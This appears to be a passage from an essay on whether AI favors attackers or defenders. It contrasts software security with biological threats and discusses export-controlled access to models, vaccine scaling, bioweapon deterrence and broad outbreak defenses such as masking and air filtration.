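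*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that the benefits of defensive AI go to those who can access, afford and operate the best systems, and that another government can cut off a country's access through export controls. Attackers could then have leading models while the country's defenders did not. The country would need either agreements that guarantee access or weaker models that it controls, because subsidies wouldn't restore access.

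### Why biology may be different

A better model may help defenders less against a biological attack. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a defender who has a very capable protein model but still can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. They suggest that governments watch for capabilities that strongly favor offense and prepare ways to restrict their spread.

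Software defenders may eventually find nearly all the flaws in a program, but there is no comparable list of possible biological viruses to work through. Chris Said, replying to Tabarrok, warned that people might need hundreds of vaccines for hundreds of new viruses. Each vaccine would also take time to make, test and deliver, while a software company can send a finished patch to millions of computers in a day.

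Tabarrok's point that attackers must also defend is weaker here too. Wei Dai, another commenter, observed that someone who wants to destroy the world with a bioweapon has nothing to protect. Such a person is also hard to deter. The lack of past attacks is only mildly reassuring, because few people have had both the ability and the wish to carry one out.

Some defenses work even against unknown viruses. Buterin imagines a city in 2042 with filtered air and pocket devices that detect a new virus, where an outbreak dies out because 60% of people wear masks or stay home when the devices alert them. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, any combination of measures that blocks more than two-thirds of infections will end the outbreak. Blocking half would only slow it, but that gives people more time to make a vaccine. Unlike a rival state, a virus can't respond to better defenses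 by buying more arms.
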